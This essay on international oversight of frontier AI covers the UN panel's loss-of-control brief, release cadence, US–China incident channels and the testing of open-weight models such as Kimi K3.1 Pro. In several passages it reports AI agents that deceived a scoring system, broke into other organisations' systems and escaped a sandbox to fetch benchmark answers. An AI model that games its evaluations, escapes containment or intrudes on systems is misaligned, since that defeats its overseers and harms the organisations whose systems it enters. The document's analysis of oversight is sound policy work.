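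The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the breach. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that humans could control more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar risks but made no recommendations.

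The panel published the brief only 26 days after METR's report, partly because thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke notes, and because it released this one as an "advance unedited version". The panel could also draw on unusually detailed accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR. If OpenAI had said nothing, the panel would have known from Hugging Face's announcement that an AI agent had attacked the company, but not whose agent it was or why it did so.

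Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with models. They would have put more weight on OpenAI's legal liability. The available evidence may partly explain the panel's emphasis. METR could investigate the agents' behaviour but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so the panel had to rely mostly on OpenAI for information about the company's own conduct. The panel did point to neglect of basic cybersecurity.

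Tucker and colleagues also argue that the text a model produces while working on a task is not evidence of humanlike intentions. This is a reasonable caution about METR's finding on motive, which relied heavily on such text. But the agents also spent days building tools to deceive the scoring system, and those actions support METR's reading whether or not the models have humanlike intentions.

The brief makes a good case for international work on incidents. AI failures can cross borders, and the panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to identify every pattern. A body that collected confidential reports from many companies could look for those patterns, but the panel has to wait for publication.

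### Release dates from April to November

The table lists major launches by the two companies in 2026. The June dates are approximate. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI was publishing results from GPT-6.2 by 24 November.

| Date | Company | Models | Days since the previous launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected users | – |
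| About 10 June | Anthropic | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | About 64 |
| Late June | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, at first for approved partners | About 16 |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | About 67 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 2 |
| 22 September | Both | Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 19 |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | 48 |
| By 24 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 | Up to 15 |

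The median gap between launches is about 19 days. Moving the uncertain dates by a few days hardly changes it, and adding any launches missing from the list would probably shorten it. For Anthropic alone, the median is about eight weeks. A forum that followed one company would have time for a four-week evaluation of each model, but a forum that followed both companies would often have to test several models at once.

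The UN panel's annual reports are too infrequent to keep up with model launches. The eight launch dates in the table are 33 days apart on average. At that pace, the two companies will have nine or ten launch dates between the first report in July 2026 and the next in May 2027. The thematic briefs are a better test of the panel's speed. The time between the disclosure and the first brief was about the same as the usual time between Anthropic's model launches.

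### Creating a body, assessing a model and taking a decision

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The comparison is more accurate about how long it takes to create an institution than about how fast an existing one can act.

| Task | Example | Time |
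|---|---|---|
| Create a body | UN panel, from the Global Digital Compact to its first meeting | 17 months |
| Write binding rules and start enforcing them | EU AI Act, from proposal to powers over general-purpose models | More than 5 years |
| Assess a model | Period the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations | 20 business days |
| Investigate an incident | METR, from its agreement with OpenAI to its report | 4 weeks |
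| Convene states | Global Dialogue, from its first meeting to its second | 10 months |
| Take a binding decision | US export controls on Mythos 5, from its launch | Days |

UN members called for the panel in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, in September 2024. The General Assembly took 11 months to agree on the panel's terms and another six to appoint its members. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its first report four months later, 21 months after the Compact. States will not have to repeat the 17 months of setup each time a new model appears. However, they would have to negotiate any new treaty or testing body separately, and agree on much harder questions than who should review published research.

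States can also meet without waiting for the next Global Dialogue. The Security Council discussed AI and international security on 23 September, two days after the panel's brief, according to the article by Tucker and colleagues. World leaders were already in New York that week, but the Council can meet at short notice at any time of year.

Getting the Security Council to agree on action would be harder. Its decisions can bind every UN member, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto them. The US government was able to restrict Mythos 5 quickly in June because it could decide alone, using a law it already had.

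### Standing powers and preset thresholds

Supporters of international oversight can reply that states do not need a treaty for each model. They could agree once on what a dangerous capability is and who must act when a model has it, much as some arms-control treaties contain emergency procedures. An official could then apply the rule within days. This is a good answer to the objection that treaties take years, and the EU's experience partly supports it. The AI Office's powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the office sent its first formal requests to companies three weeks later.

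The breach also shows that a standing power can fail to cover a serious incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, judges that the incident probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. OpenAI never intended to market the model that did most of the damage. EU legislators had reason to exempt ordinary research, but the exemption also covers experiments that can harm another company.

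A threshold based on capability would avoid that problem. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers create AIs above a specified capability level, which would cover a model whether or not its developer planned to sell it. But measuring capability requires access to unreleased models and several weeks of testing.

States could instead set a threshold based on incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another organisation's systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without access to OpenAI's models, so a forum would not need to test a model before starting an inquiry. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and independent researchers to conduct or review the most serious investigations. If OpenAI had been required to admit investigators, METR could have started soon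 after 21 July without first negotiating an agreement, and its investigation could have covered OpenAI's safeguards. An incident threshold applies only after harm has begun, so states would still need capability tests to prevent the first serious attack.

Thresholds also become outdated. A hacking score that seemed alarming in April may be ordinary by November, and an attack that no test covers may matter more. Requiring every member state to approve each revision would bring back the delays of treaty-making. States could let a technical committee revise the tests and keep control of the penalties themselves, but governments that distrust the committee might refuse to act on its results.

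### Anthropic's self-imposed delays

A developer can give evaluators more time by slowing down. Anthropic had made temporary changes to its pace by early September, when Fortune (2026) quoted former OpenAI employee Steven Adler calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced longer delays. Anthropic would postpone its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

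Fourteen days is half the time METR needed from its agreement to its report, and half of the EU code's 20 business days, which is four weeks. An evaluator who already had access and a prepared set of tests could learn something useful in that time. But the wait applies to one kind of research inside Anthropic and does not give outsiders a right to test the model.

The six-week delay comes before training, when there is no finished model to evaluate. Six weeks would otherwise be long enough for a full evaluation and some discussion of the results. Anthropic can use the time to improve security, and an institute could use it to build tests or negotiate access. The delay may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone those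 capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. This pause could help a forum more, because evaluators could test a finished model before most customers received it. But Anthropic alone will decide when the filters are good enough, so a foreign institute would have to arrange access without knowing how long the pause would last.

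## Contacts between the United States and China on AI risk

Most developers of frontier models are subject to the authority of either the American or the Chinese government. A forum of only these two governments would not need a compromise among 193 states, and each would have to trust only one other government with its secrets. In September 2026 they agreed to create such a forum, with a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither has since announced sharing any test results with the other.

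### The September agreement

The two governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024, but the talks produced no concrete results, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

President Trump revived the subject on a visit to Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the countries would set up a protocol on best practices, to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors" (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). China's foreign ministry soon confirmed that the governments would hold talks (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

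Trade negotiators mainly coordinate these talks, according to an analysis from Fudan University that cites Reuters. They already meet often, which helps, but they also bargain over tariffs and chips, so either side could hold up a safety question to gain something on trade. In September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase. There, American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

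Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers them in three sentences. The American text is almost the same, but uses "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to AI. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported, and in November in the Chinese text. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

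### After the Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). A longer Chinese account adds that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation (Yang and Wang, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026). Neither account mentions the dialogue or the incident channel. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

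The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two Chinese accounts contain only Xi's broader remark about human control. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a machine's advice is technically involved in each decision, but probably not as closely as most people would want.

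It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The Korea Times suggested that the exchange might be the leaders' own meeting. Two days before that meeting, the governments had announced no separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the presidents' conversation counted as the exchange, the two sides met their deadline, but possibly without involving anyone who tests models.

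### The missing rules for the incident channel

The governments have not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notice would contain (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to EconoTimes, their public statements also do not name the staff who would run the channel or specify what should happen after an alert.

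OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether an intrusion with no known theft of patient records was serious enough to report, and whether to use the AI channel or the planned military one. If Chinese officials had found the intrusion first, they might have mistaken it for an American attack.

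Supporters of the channel often point to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a 1987 US–Soviet agreement. The American and Russian centres operate around the clock and exchange short, formatted messages about arms-control agreements. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees value in the model but notes that a government knows what it has done with its own missiles, whereas private companies hold most of the information about frontier AI. The Hugging Face breach showed that a company may be slow to recognise what its own agents are doing, and the White House cannot warn Beijing about something the developer has not noticed.

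A channel for governments to notify each other of AI failures depends on domestic reporting rules. The American AI task force's reporting requirement for developers could supply some of the information needed. Al-Sayed worries that such notices would draw attention away from the companies responsible for the failures.

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Neither has any means of verification or enforcement, so they cannot establish whether a model is dangerous, but they could still prevent a disaster. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network might leave a government minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*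 (2026)). In that situation, a prompt and believable phone call would be more useful than an evaluation that takes four weeks.

### China's case for the United Nations

Asked in September whether talks with the United States were a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wanted the UN to be "the main channel" and was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed that China and the United States discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). These positions are compatible if the two powers draft rules that the UN then debates, although smaller states might feel that the important decisions had already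 been made.

China gives fairness as its reason. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative held that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed "exclusive groups" that hold others back. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the institute network. When the network's members agree on how to test a model, companies and regulators elsewhere may adopt their method, and Chinese developers would then have to meet a standard that no Chinese institute helped to write. American export controls affect China even more directly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over these controls and over AI chips remained open after the November talks.

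China also has practical reasons to prefer the UN. It can expect more support from developing countries there than in a group of rich democracies. It also has to disclose very little, because the UN's scientific panel has no right to data from Chinese or American developers. A request from a UN body to examine an unreleased Chinese model would be a better test of China's commitment.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

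China has also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in Shanghai in July 2025, and the government suggested basing the organisation there. Li argued that countries' approaches to governing AI were fragmented, and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese government presented the organisation as a way to share technology, help poorer countries build up their own AI, and align rules and technical standards. It also said the organisation would support the UN's role.

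The membership is harder to establish. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. These partnerships may indicate who would be interested in joining, but they are not equivalent to membership of an international organisation.

China's 2025 outline for an international AI organisation in Shanghai concentrated on development and standards rather than on a laboratory for frontier models or a confidentiality regime. Such an organisation could usefully train evaluators in countries that have none and pay for computing power. To judge dangerous capabilities, it would still need access to models and a way to protect the results. American companies would be unlikely to give unreleased models to a body in Shanghai, and the US government could forbid them to. Its best source of unreleased models would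 therefore be Chinese companies, if China allowed them to share.

### Who tests frontier models in China

China has no single equivalent of AISI. The main counterpart for foreign safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The members have the researchers and computers, so a foreign government that wants to discuss a particular test probably needs to talk to one of them.

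Some of these members do work much like AISI's. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of recent models for dangers that included hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication. It found that none had crossed its "red lines", though some had passed its lower warning levels. The laboratory and the Beijing Academy also build models, so a Chinese company might hesitate to give its unreleased model to a competitor. An American company would have the same worry, as well as political ones.

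Chinese regulators have legal powers that AISI lacks. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering them to the public in China. The technical standard for these assessments concentrates on content, such as political material the government bans, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model can pass by refusing to answer prohibited questions and still be very good at breaking into networks. The rules also exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public in China, a gap similar to the one in the EU's AI Act.

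Public examples of a Chinese developer giving a foreign institute pre-release access are hard to find. Foreign evaluators usually test a Chinese model after the developer releases its weights. Chinese developers have some reason to be wary of American evaluators in particular, because giving CAISI access would help the US government, which restricts their supply of chips.

### What each side risks by sharing

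Western officials have good reasons not to send China a full evaluation report. A report on an American model's hacking skills could show how far ahead the model is, which instructions brought out its best performance, and which software flaws it found that American companies have not yet fixed. A Chinese team could try the same instructions on its own models. An incident notice reveals less, but it can still show that a laboratory's security is weak, which could help spies choose a target.

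Chinese officials face the same problem in reverse. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that protecting intellectual property would be high on the agenda, and that Chinese commentators expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. If they are right, the United States could use evidence that a Chinese model had become dangerous as a reason to cut off its developer's chips. The developer would then have a motive to hide that evidence, even from its own government.

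Limiting talks to the United States and China does not solve the secrecy problem, because the two are rivals. Ten allies may leak a secret, but they seldom want to use it against its owner. China's complaint about being excluded is strongest for standards, which affect developers everywhere and contain few secrets. It is weaker for detailed findings about unreleased models, because no government can reasonably expect a rival to explain how to carry out an attack. Warnings about software flaws that affect both countries fall in between.

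### What rivals can exchange at low cost

An incident notice could briefly state the time, the systems affected, whether the AI agent is still running and whom to call, without describing the model. The sender would have to admit a failure, but the receiver could check much of the notice against its own computer logs. A false notice about an intrusion would therefore be harder to sustain than a false claim about a secret model's abilities.

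The United States and China already share more sensitive information than this about crime. According to the September list in Xinhua, their police forces had recently worked together on several cases involving synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had caught dozens of suspects in the two countries. Such cooperation requires each side to disclose something about its investigations. It suggests that the governments could also exchange warnings about criminals who use AI, which was close to Bessent's original aim in May. It gives less reason to expect warnings about state hackers, because each government would be reporting on its own people.

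American and Chinese institutes could also work together on test methods. They could repeat the institute network's first joint exercise, in which national teams compared their scores for an open-weight model. This would reveal nothing about unreleased models, but the institutes would need to leave out tests for weapons and advanced hacking. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise suggested starting with technical information that gives away no sensitive details, but warned that distrust could slow even this.

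Britain has shown that a Western government can bring the relevant Chinese officials together for talks on AI. In May 2025 the two countries held an AI dialogue in Beijing, which the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms-control department co-chaired. Officials from China's internet regulator and science ministry took part, as did the British department that houses AISI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Such a meeting doesn't require either side to hand over a model, but it lets officials learn whom to contact when a model causes a problem.

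The United States may want to discuss more than incidents. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the American side expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems, but China's public summary did not mention them. The two governments could begin by telling each other which tests they require and who runs them.

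## Kimi K3.1 Pro and what open weights let any forum test

A foreign institute needs no agreement with Beijing or Washington to test a model whose weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the label "open-weight" described only an intention until the company did so. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and any forum with enough hardware has since been able to download the model and test it for as long as it likes. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the company's own licence instead of a standard open-source one, so a careful forum would read the terms first.

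Kimi K3.1 Pro is strong enough to be worth testing. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. If every government can download a model this good, the few institutes with privileged access to closed models may have less of an advantage than before.

### What the weights give an evaluator

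An evaluator who holds the weights has every level of access to the model, from black-box to white-box. The evaluator can also repeat tests on the same model, because downloaded weights stay the same, whereas a company can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone. If two institutes get different scores from the same weights, they can look for the cause in their methods.

Holding the weights also protects the evaluator's secrets. The questions never leave the evaluator's computers, so an institute could run a test based on classified knowledge of weapons without showing it to the developer or to the developer's government. Some research is impossible any other way. AISI has a team that studies what happens inside models, and part of its work requires weights, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

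The weights don't come with the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe. Without it, an evaluator can't easily tell whether a model solved a problem or memorized the answer. Developers also don't release their internal versions or most of their own test results, so a forum could not have downloaded the internal model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach.

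An evaluator that tests a model in-house is also responsible for containing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, escaped a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### Hardware and cost

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. K3, the model Moonshot built it on, uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. This saves much computation but little memory, because different fragments need different parameters, so all of them have to be kept in memory.

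At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 20 chips would barely hold the model. Three standard servers with eight chips each would leave room to run it. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, the three servers would cost about $2,300 a day, or roughly $65,000 for a four-week evaluation. With newer chips that have twice the memory, two servers could be enough.

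Further training can require much more memory. A common method of training every parameter needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 45 terabytes in total, which is more than 300 H200s can hold. Evaluators can usually avoid this by training only a small set of added parameters, which is often enough to stop a model refusing requests.

Even if these estimates are too low by half, a middle-sized country could afford the costs. Canada's institute, for example, has about C$10 million a year. A small forum would probably find it harder to hire people who can keep a model of this size running on three servers, write good tests and notice when the model is cheating.

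### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American institute, regularly tests Chinese open-weight models. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published a detailed report in July on GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that it had set the model up correctly. It published the report 22 days after the model's release. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

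| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hacking challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
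| OTIS AIME 2025: advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on the public science and mathematics tests but far worse on PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, while CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model six months older. A forum that had the same weights but only the public science and mathematics tests could easily have believed that GLM-5.2 had caught up with Opus 4.8.

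CAISI also had the advantage of testing the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. An institute without such access can measure what GLM-5.2 can do, but would have trouble working out how far it is behind the American models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it, but it never refused when working as an agent on ten exploit-building tasks. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusal training, but CAISI did not try this, so these results understate how easily an attacker could misuse the model.

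### Kimi K3 before and after its weights

CAISI and AISI tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. According to CAISI (2026), the two bodies ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability used a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models.

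On that benchmark, ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points deserve little weight. But in the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, K3 succeeded in none of 41 attempts, while the strongest models succeeded in an average of 20.

The institutes also put K3 in a simulated company network and had it attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-protected company, but many small organisations are not well protected.

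Moonshot later published K3's weights. The security company Irregular found K3 much more reliable than earlier open-weight models over long attacks. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 solved at least part of a test on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

Public weights do not guarantee a prompt public test. On 25 November, three weeks after K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s publications list did not include an evaluation of the model. AISI may have tested it privately, but any ministry waiting for AISI's opinion had no published evaluation to consult.

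### Moonshot's claim about hacking material

Moonshot says it removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot argues that attackers already had a better model, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also open, scored 85.7%.

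Outsiders can run K3, K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash on the same hacking tests and see whether the three models finish in the order Moonshot gave. They can't check the 90.5% figure, because Moonshot kept the uncut version to itself, so they have to trust the company about how much difference the cuts made.

For defenders, it matters more whether an attacker can put the missing skill back. There is some evidence that removing the relevant training data makes this harder. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered out text on dangerous biology before the first stage of training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge. The AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, said the method could be more than ten times as effective as defences added after training.

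Moonshot's case looks less promising. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so the cuts probably affected only the later training and left whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering the training data of open protein models was effective, but that the effects did not necessarily survive further training.

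An evaluator with the weights could settle this by training K3.1 Pro on hacking material and recording how much training it takes to raise the score to 90%. If a few hours on rented chips are enough, Moonshot's precaution will stop only attackers who don't try to retrain the model. No forum needs Moonshot's permission to run this test, and the result would help governments decide whether to ask other developers to take the same precaution.

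### How far open models are behind

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from two months to eight, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, across five subjects | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, by the length of task they can do | About 4.4 months |
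| Raschka, December 2026 | K3.1 Pro, on a general index | 64 days when its weights came out |

The CAISI figure comes from Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). For each open model, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between the release of the first public closed model with the same score and the release of the open model's weights. The results show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175. AISI's figures are better evidence that the gap has narrowed, at least for hacking, because AISI had measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025.

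A model can be slightly behind on a general index and far behind in a dangerous skill. K3 was about three months behind by Raschka's measure, but it never achieved the most serious kind of attack on ExploitBench. A forum that tested K3 and assumed closed models of the same period were about as dangerous would have badly underestimated them. AISI also warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

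Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AISI's pre-release access therefore gives it a lead of more than 64 days over a forum that relies on open weights.

The forum also needs time to test the model. A four-week test starting on 4 November would have finished on about 2 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 had already been out for three weeks. At launch, K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

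Open weights therefore reduce the privileged institutes' advantage but do not remove it. A new institute can use them to train its staff on a strong model, check a developer's claims and warn its own country about a model that local criminals can download. But it cannot reliably infer from an open model what the newest closed model can do.

### Testing after release

A test of a closed model can still affect its release, or lead the company to withdraw it later. AISI points out that a developer can't monitor users, ban them or take the model back once it has published the weights. Evaluators who download K3.1 Pro get it on the same day as everyone else, including attackers.

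Their findings can still help defenders prepare. A dangerous skill usually appears in closed models first, so an institute that can test those models has a few months to tell hospitals and power companies what to repair before an open model has the same skill. Institutes that rely on open weights get no such warning. The attacks are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

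A forum could ask developers for the weights a few weeks before they publish them. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 12 days before it released the weights, so its business can evidently accommodate a short wait. But the forum would again depend on the developer's permission.

### Whether developers will keep publishing weights

A forum that relies on open models also needs developers to keep releasing strong ones. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The proposal did not stop the release of K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days later. But the exemption protects models that people can already download, and a new model is not public until its developer releases it. If the final rules require a licence for that release, officials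 could hold back a model they thought too dangerous or too useful to rivals. They have not said they would, and the simplified licensing suggests that China wants open-source releases to continue.

The United States could also restrict the use of Chinese models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advised Britain not to copy any such restrictions, because British start-ups rely on cheap open models. A ban on commercial use would not necessarily stop a government institute from testing a model, but a badly written ban might.

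Developers' interests are harder to predict. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not. A company with plenty of chips would have less reason to give its best model away. Because Amazon released Ergo, forums don't depend entirely on China for open weights, but Ergo was about three months behind K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure.

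### Sharing findings about a model that nobody can recall

A forum that tests K3.1 Pro on its own computers sees none of Moonshot's trade secrets and needs no non-disclosure agreement. This removes one of the main obstacles to sharing results among many countries. The remaining risk is that a finding will help an attacker, which depends on what the finding contains.

The model's test scores are fairly safe to share because attackers can download the model and measure its abilities themselves. Hiding a score mostly keeps that information from defenders. The same applies to a plain warning that the model can break into a certain type of network. But if K3.1 Pro finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, the evaluator should tell the software's maker first, because a repair protects users against attacks using any model.

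Methods are more dangerous to share for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If someone publishes a way around the safeguards of Claude or ChatGPT, the company can block it. Nobody can fix the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded, so a method for restoring its hacking skills would work for as long as anyone ran the model. Skilled state hackers could probably develop the method themselves, so secrecy is less useful against them, but publishing it would help the many criminals who could not. An evaluator could instead tell every government how much training it took to restore the skills, and give the training material only to those who need to repeat the test.

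## How the IAEA keeps secrets and uses intelligence

A forum that tests closed models has to keep much of what it learns secret, even from most of its own members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced this problem for decades. Its inspectors check that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It has about 180 members, some of them enemies of each other. Its rules keep most inspection data from most members, but journalists regularly obtain its confidential reports. In 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency, accusing it of helping Iran's enemies.

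### What the Agency may tell its members

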